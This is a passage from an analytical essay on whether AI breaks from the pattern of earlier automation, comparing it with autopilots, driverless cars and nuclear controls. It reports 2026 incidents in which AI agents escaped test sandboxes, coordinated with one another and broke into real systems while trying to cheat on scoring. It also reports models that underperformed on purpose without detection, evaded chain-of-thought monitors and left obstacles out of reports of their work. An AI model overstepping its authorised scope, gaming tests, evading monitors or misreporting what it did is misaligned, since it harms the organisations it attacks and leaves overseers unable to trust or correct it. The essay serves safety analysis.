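The evidence from aviation is also weaker than the proposals suggest. Ong and colleagues offer expert opinion and report no trial of their remedies. In Casner's simulator experiment, pilots who said they had practised instrument failures in training handled them no better than the other pilots. Removing the AI without warning might work better than a drill that everyone expects, but hospitals would have to test this without putting patients at risk.

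### The pace of adoption and the means of control

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" also supports the continuity argument. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from the changes people and organisations must make to use them. A sudden advance in methods doesn't remove the delays in developing products and adapting to them.

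In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The sepsis program that performed poorly in outside tests shows why caution is sensible. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This made the program look accurate during development, but a warning is of little use once the doctor has started treatment.

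Narayanan and Kapoor also give the example of self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also used experience to improve their systems, but they could extend testing on real roads only as far as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a "capability-reliability gap". According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy.

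Slow adoption gives people time to learn how a system fails, but it doesn't show that AI has the same effects as earlier automation. Adoption is also more certain to be slow in aviation than in medicine. An airline can't install an autopilot that regulators haven't approved, but a doctor can ask a chatbot a question on a phone even if the hospital hasn't adopted one.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person should approve every decision an AI system makes. They think that such approvals become a formality, or that competitors who skip them win. They prefer methods that engineers already use, including audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown at set limits, restricted access and reversible actions. For tasks too fast for people, their model is reactor control, where machines handle the fast parts and people control the system as a whole. They predict that more and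 more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

This would extend supervisory control from cockpits to much of the economy. If the known effects of automation also carry over, many more people would be supervising automated systems, a job that people tend to do badly. The two halves of the continuity argument are consistent, but together they are less reassuring than the essay's tone.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic about control partly because they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that experiments in which people give up a small sum for charity don't settle this, since people often do that willingly. The prediction matters because an overseer is a weak safeguard against a system that can talk people out of stopping it.

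Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered critics several times. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they explain that their argument doesn't assume AI will stop improving. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, so better software can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise have become obvious. They also maintain that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which is a much bolder claim than that adoption will be slow.

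The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say he accepts their view of the economy but thinks that AI's unforeseen abilities make it abnormally dangerous and justify extraordinary government action. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so a hospital that is slow to use it can still be attacked by someone who isn't. They would address this danger by strengthening defences throughout society, which they think would be less costly and more effective than trying to keep powerful AI out of circulation.

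### Mindell's three myths

The word "stage" suggests that one kind of machine gives way to the next in a fixed order. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell rejects three beliefs that make this order seem natural. The myth of linear progress is that machines develop from direct human control to remote control to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. The myth of full autonomy is that machines can work entirely on their own.

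Mindell's evidence from undersea vehicles mainly concerns the idea that automation progresses linearly. Engineers expected these vehicles to eventually become fully automatic, but full automation became less useful as communications improved. According to MIT News, Mindell found that the vehicles work better when they have even a little communication with people.

The time delays that Sheridan studied help explain this. An underwater vehicle without a cable can exchange messages only by sound, which is slow, so it needs a computer to handle the details. A fibre-optic cable carries messages almost instantly, so a person on the ship can handle the details instead. Mars rovers need more independence because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, but people on Earth still choose what the rovers investigate. In these cases, how much autonomy a machine has depends on the quality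 of the connection as well as on how advanced the machine is.

Spacecraft don't fit the expected order either. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than NASA's, mainly because their computers were less advanced. Apollo's better computer let the astronauts take part in the landing, which gave them new work rather than just taking over some of their old work. Mindell said "there is no natural kind of progress" and thought people should choose the kind they want.

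Mindell therefore supports the idea of continuity in the sense that he expects people to stay involved as machines improve, and he values machines that extend human perception. But he does not see automation as progressing toward full autonomy, so he would not accept that AI is the next stage. His examples come mostly from expensive vehicles with expert crews who wanted to take part in the work. Many car passengers would rather read or sleep, so cars are a harder test of his view.

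### His doubts about driverless cars

Mindell made several claims about driverless cars in 2015, and some have lasted better than others:

| Mindell's view in 2015 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous vehicles would appear in niche settings such as university campuses and Disney World | Waymo's taxis carry passengers on public streets in several American cities, though only in areas the company has chosen |
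| Nobody had demonstrated a driverless car that was safer | Waymo's researchers report far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the same areas |
| The fully driverless model would not be the most successful one | Still open: almost all cars have a driver, but several companies have tried to remove the driver and one now runs a large service |

He was too pessimistic about where the cars could operate, since they now drive on city streets, which are not a controlled environment. He was right that there was no good evidence of their safety at the time. He also argued that human drivers constantly make small corrections that prevent accidents without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to distrust a list of drivers' mistakes, but a much weaker objection to Waymo's results, because the human crash rate they are compared with already reflects the accidents that drivers avoided.

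Narayanan and Kapoor note that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and that Cruise was due to close in 2025, while Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did best. They think the companies' safety records contributed to these outcomes. This is plausible for Cruise, which lost its licence to operate in California, but a handful of companies is too small a sample to show how much of Waymo's success came from caution rather than from its early start and wealthy parent company.

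Mindell's most durable claim may be that advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. Waymo's remote staff fit this description loosely, since they respond to the cars' requests for help but don't drive. But if that much human involvement counts, almost no machine could be called fully autonomous, because somebody always chooses its destination or repairs it. A more useful test is whether a person can correct a mistake before it does harm, and Waymo's remote staff usually can't act in time to prevent a crash.

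## The argument that AI breaks the pattern

Audits, monitoring and automatic shutdown, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, work best when engineers can say in advance what a system should do and can tell afterwards what it did. The case against continuity is that AI makes both so much harder that the remedies of aviation and nuclear power no longer suffice. It consists of five claims:

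1. Nobody can state in advance the conditions in which a general-purpose model works.
2. Untrained people use such models for tasks of every kind.
3. AI agents may choose means that lie outside the task people authorised.
4. People may be unable to judge the work.
5. AI's abilities change faster than safety practice can learn.

The argument that AI breaks the pattern can survive the loss of some of its claims, whereas the continuity argument fails if any of its three premises is false. If agents regularly bypassed the barriers engineers set, for example, the old remedies would be in doubt even if every user were well trained. Each claim still has to identify a difference that defeats those remedies, because every new machine differs from its predecessors in some way.

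### Limits that nobody can write down

Pilots may use an automatic landing system only within its certified limits. Ong and colleagues point out that designers also gave such automation explicit failure modes and standard alerts, so it could warn the crew when it reached a limit. These limits work because someone can measure whether the aircraft is within them.

A language model has no equivalent of the wind reading to show how far a doctor's question is from its training text, and a small change in the question can greatly affect the answer. In Shin's tests, asking for a work-up of a nodule instead of a list of every important finding made models leave out a danger they could recognise.

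Testing can't easily fill the gap. Suppose a medical model's accuracy depended on only 20 yes-or-no features of a question, such as whether the patient is a child. These features would form 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 3 billion trials in all, each with a known right answer. An automatic landing also depends on several conditions at once, but engineers can skip most of the tests because they can predict the results from physics. A system that copes with crosswinds of 10 and 20 knots, for example, will almost certainly cope with 15. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting a model's accuracy on one combination of features from its accuracy on others.

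Older automation also failed in ways its users did not foresee. Pilots knew nothing about MCAS, and the Royal Majesty's officers did not realise that their satellite receiver had stopped using satellites. A written operating envelope can leave out the condition that matters most, so older automation and AI differ less than they seem to. But in both cases investigators found the missing condition, and engineers could turn it into a rule, such as having MCAS compare two angle-of-attack vanes. A developer who finds that an AI model omits something can retrain it on better examples, but retraining changes values that also affect the model's other answers. Nobody can read those values to confirm that the fault has gone.

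The claim is much weaker for a program with one job, because the trouble comes more from a program's generality than from its ability to learn. The Swedish breast-screening program reads one kind of X-ray from one kind of patient, so a hospital can state where it has evidence that the program works. EASA's proposed approval process starts with such a statement.

### Users without training

Pak and colleagues argue that researchers established the classical effects of automation "exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains". One example is the lumberjack effect, a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures, named for the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They think such effects could persist, intensify or change into something else with generative AI.

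"Exclusively" is too strong if it refers to professional training, because the participants in Skitka's experiment on automation bias were students, and many later experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. But in all of those studies, the researchers had explained the task and knew the right answer. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, a lease and a wiring fault in one evening, nobody has explained the task to them or knows the right answers in advance.

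Car drivers fall between these extremes, because they have a licence but seldom any training on their car's automation. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes a survey of Tesla drivers who used Autopilot. Forty-six per cent believed it improved their awareness of the situation, but 45 per cent reported more complacency and 21 per cent reported relying on it too much. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thinks awareness may really be better at some moments, when the driver is free to look around, and worse at others.

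But people can't tell which moment they are in. Endsley's earlier analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. An airline can use a simulator test to discover this mismatch, but nobody gives chatbot users a comparable test.

These are known effects in less familiar users, which suggests that the effects persist but gives little evidence about whether they get stronger. Even weak effects would matter at a large scale. If a billion people each asked one health question a month, and one answer in 100,000 led to serious harm, 10,000 people a month would be seriously harmed. The harm rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

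Employers can limit untrained use. A hospital could allow only trained staff to use a model, and only for approved tasks, much as an airline restricts who may fly a 777. This would not stop a doctor from consulting a model on a phone, but most of the work would again take place under conditions that researchers have studied. Pak and colleagues call the size and direction of the effects an open question, so their paper identifies a serious gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the old findings no longer hold.

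### Agents that left the assigned task

The autopilot near Cali flew to the wrong beacon because a pilot selected it, and MCAS lowered the nose because its designers had specified that response to a high reading. In 2026 two companies reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The tests measured how well the companies' models could attack computers, but the models were allowed to attack only practice targets.

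OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised task | Attack practice software, each agent working alone in isolation | Find hidden information on a fictional network |
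| Internet access | Blocked | Open by mistake, though the instructions said there was none |
| What happened | Agents escaped, communicated with one another and entered OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Models entered the systems of three real organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs |
| When | Attack on Hugging Face from 11 July | From April onwards |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review |

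The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the intrusion. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already observed an agent posting messages and gaining forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs. OpenAI lacked effective oversight because one group had the information and another had the authority to act on it.

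Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

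Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents were also trying to get past a scoring check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain, so these attempts gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part.

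Wijk and colleagues' account is independent but limited. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, studied a period that OpenAI had chosen, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI could also redact confidential information, although the researchers say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

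In Anthropic's incidents, the three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

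A related weakness appeared in a model intended for customers, though OpenAI's checks caught it before release. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company's reasons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), were that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done.

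#### Whether these were ordinary engineering faults

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). The company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody checked. The fault is similar to a ship's depth alarm being set to zero. OpenAI had another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

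OpenAI's July incident fits the explanation less well. The company had tested and validated the isolated environment, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI also failed in an ordinary way, by not applying its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for.

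Even a mundane gap in a barrier matters more when the system behind it is looking for gaps. If each of *N* agents has an independent chance *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the failure target for each demand on Sizewell B's protection system, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent with 10,000 agents and 95 per cent with 30,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Once they could communicate, one agent's discovery was available to the rest.

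Security engineers already design barriers against intruders who search for weaknesses, but it is unusual to need them against the tool doing the work. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. That number makes it hard to treat the July incident as a freak event, although the article does not say how serious the other incidents were.

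### Work that people cannot judge

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other programs to search this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

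OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Both findings may be right, but the first makes the second harder to interpret. If the monitor detected 90 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 70 per cent of Astra's, for example, half as many flags would mean that actual misbehaviour fell by about 36 per cent. Detection would have to halve to explain the whole improvement, and OpenAI's worst results came from tests in which it pushed the model to hide. Astra therefore probably did behave better, but by an uncertain amount.

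The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better still at evading this monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects the method to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Pilots in a simulator also know they are being tested, but their examiners don't usually have to worry that they will deliberately fly badly.

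People have long relied on machines whose work they could not do or follow. No X-29 pilot could have made the 40 corrections a second that the aircraft's computers made, and merchant crews trusted Sperry's gyropilot for years before anyone analysed it mathematically. Pilots and crews could judge these machines by their results, as a ship's officer can see that the ship is holding its heading without knowing any control theory.

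Checking results works well when they appear quickly and people can measure them for themselves. It works badly for advice about a disease that takes years to develop, or for a program with a hidden flaw. It also fails if the only evidence of the result is the machine's own report. Infobae reports that, when describing their work, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. An agent's statement that it has finished is a little like the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the command sent to the valve. In both cases, the remedy is to measure independently what happened.

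AI developers increasingly use other machines for that measurement. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the most severe alerts, the company expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping by default is sensible for a training run but impossible for an aircraft in flight. Staff also have just half an hour to understand what a large number of agents have been doing.

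### Endsley's five ironies

Forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Endsley argued that its warnings still apply to AI, and added five ironies of AI's own:

| Endsley's irony | Its position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is still not that intelligent | Partly overtaken |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people can understand it | Survives: new versions also make users' knowledge out of date |
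| The more capable the AI, the worse people are at compensating for its shortcomings | Survives for as long as it has shortcomings that people must correct |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases and know when to use it | Survives: a model can recognise a danger and still omit it |
| The more natural the AI's communication, the harder it is to judge its trustworthiness | Survives: a fluent report may leave out the problems |

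On the first irony, Endsley wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT was an excellent mimic, and that machine learning coped poorly with novel situations and lacked a model of cause and effect. She still held this view in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, where she said AI only recognises statistical patterns.

Later results are hard to reconcile with that description. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, which sells the model, reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

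Endsley also set a more demanding standard, that an intelligent system should recognise the limits of its abilities and perform gracefully when it reaches them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell far short of this standard. They could find security flaws that experts had missed, but many could not give up on an impossible task. Agents also still need human help with long tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours.

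Endsley concluded from her first irony that AI would not take over tasks completely and would have to work with people. That is no longer true for some tasks, since some taxis now have no driver, but it still reasonably describes most work in hospitals and cockpits.

The other four ironies don't depend on the first. In three of them, Endsley explicitly describes a problem that grows as AI becomes more intelligent or capable, so better test scores make them more relevant. Endsley explains the remaining one by saying that people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for evidence about it, which can reinforce the machine's bias. A more capable model would make more convincing recommendations. The ironies would matter less only if AI became so reliable that nobody needed to correct it, or if it learned to report accurately when a situation was beyond its abilities. Endsley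 recommends working on the second, along with displays that show what the AI has detected, what it expects to happen and how confident it is.

### Release dates and the pace of learning

According to Ong and colleagues, aviation began to take the human side of automation seriously in the late 1970s, and the resulting reforms became normal practice only by the late 1990s. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. At that rate, it would release eight models in the 20 months for which the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. One interval is weak evidence of a trend, but 75 days is short compared with almost any safety study. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an AI system's misbehaviour could take weeks or months.

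An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident still applies to later crews. But a hospital that spends a year studying how doctors work with an AI model may learn about a version that nobody uses any more. New versions could arrive even faster if AI helps to develop them, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that it rates "High" for the ability to help improve AI systems.

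The comparison with aviation is unfair to AI in some respects. AI developers can read about how automation changed the pilot's job, which the aviation industry had to discover for itself. They can also collect evidence faster. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to review its test records, while French investigators took three years to publish their final report on Air France 447. But Anthropic's earliest incidents had gone unnoticed since April, so fast analysis helped only after the review began.

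Companies can also slow down, as some did in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back one large training run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted training. After the September incident, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause ended on 1 October.

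During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents succeeded, and the company fixed the flaws they found, tightened its network restrictions and barred its models from the internet during training. It said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a review from earlier in the year, which had found several other weaknesses. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

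OpenAI's pauses had ended by mid-November, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. The pauses led to real repairs, but they lasted days or weeks, and the company decided when to stop and restart. By contrast, the FAA, not Boeing, decided when the 737 MAX could return to service in the United States. A voluntary pause also doesn't bind competitors, and OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach comparable abilities soon. In September OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

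### Differences in kind and in degree

AI differs from earlier automation in kind, rather than in degree, where the earlier remedies would need a different basis and not just more effort. By this test, agents that go beyond the authorised task are a difference in kind. Autopilots and protection systems could fail dangerously, but they did not search for ways round their designers' barriers. More careful configuration would have prevented some of the 2026 incidents, but the people who build the barriers now also have to allow for the possibility that the system itself may try to get past them.

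Nobody can state the operating limits of a general-purpose AI model, so operators can't be trained to stay within them. This makes such models different in kind from earlier automation, while a program that does one job, such as reading breast X-rays, differs in this respect only by degree.

Untrained users and rapid change are also differences of degree. Employers can restrict access and require training, and companies or regulators can lengthen the time between releases. Both measures take effort and money, but aviation has done the equivalent.

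AI's work is harder to judge than that of earlier automation, but so far the difference is one of degree, because people can check many results without following the reasoning behind them. It would become a difference in kind if models could reliably conceal what they had done as well as how they had reasoned, because people would then have no trustworthy result to check.
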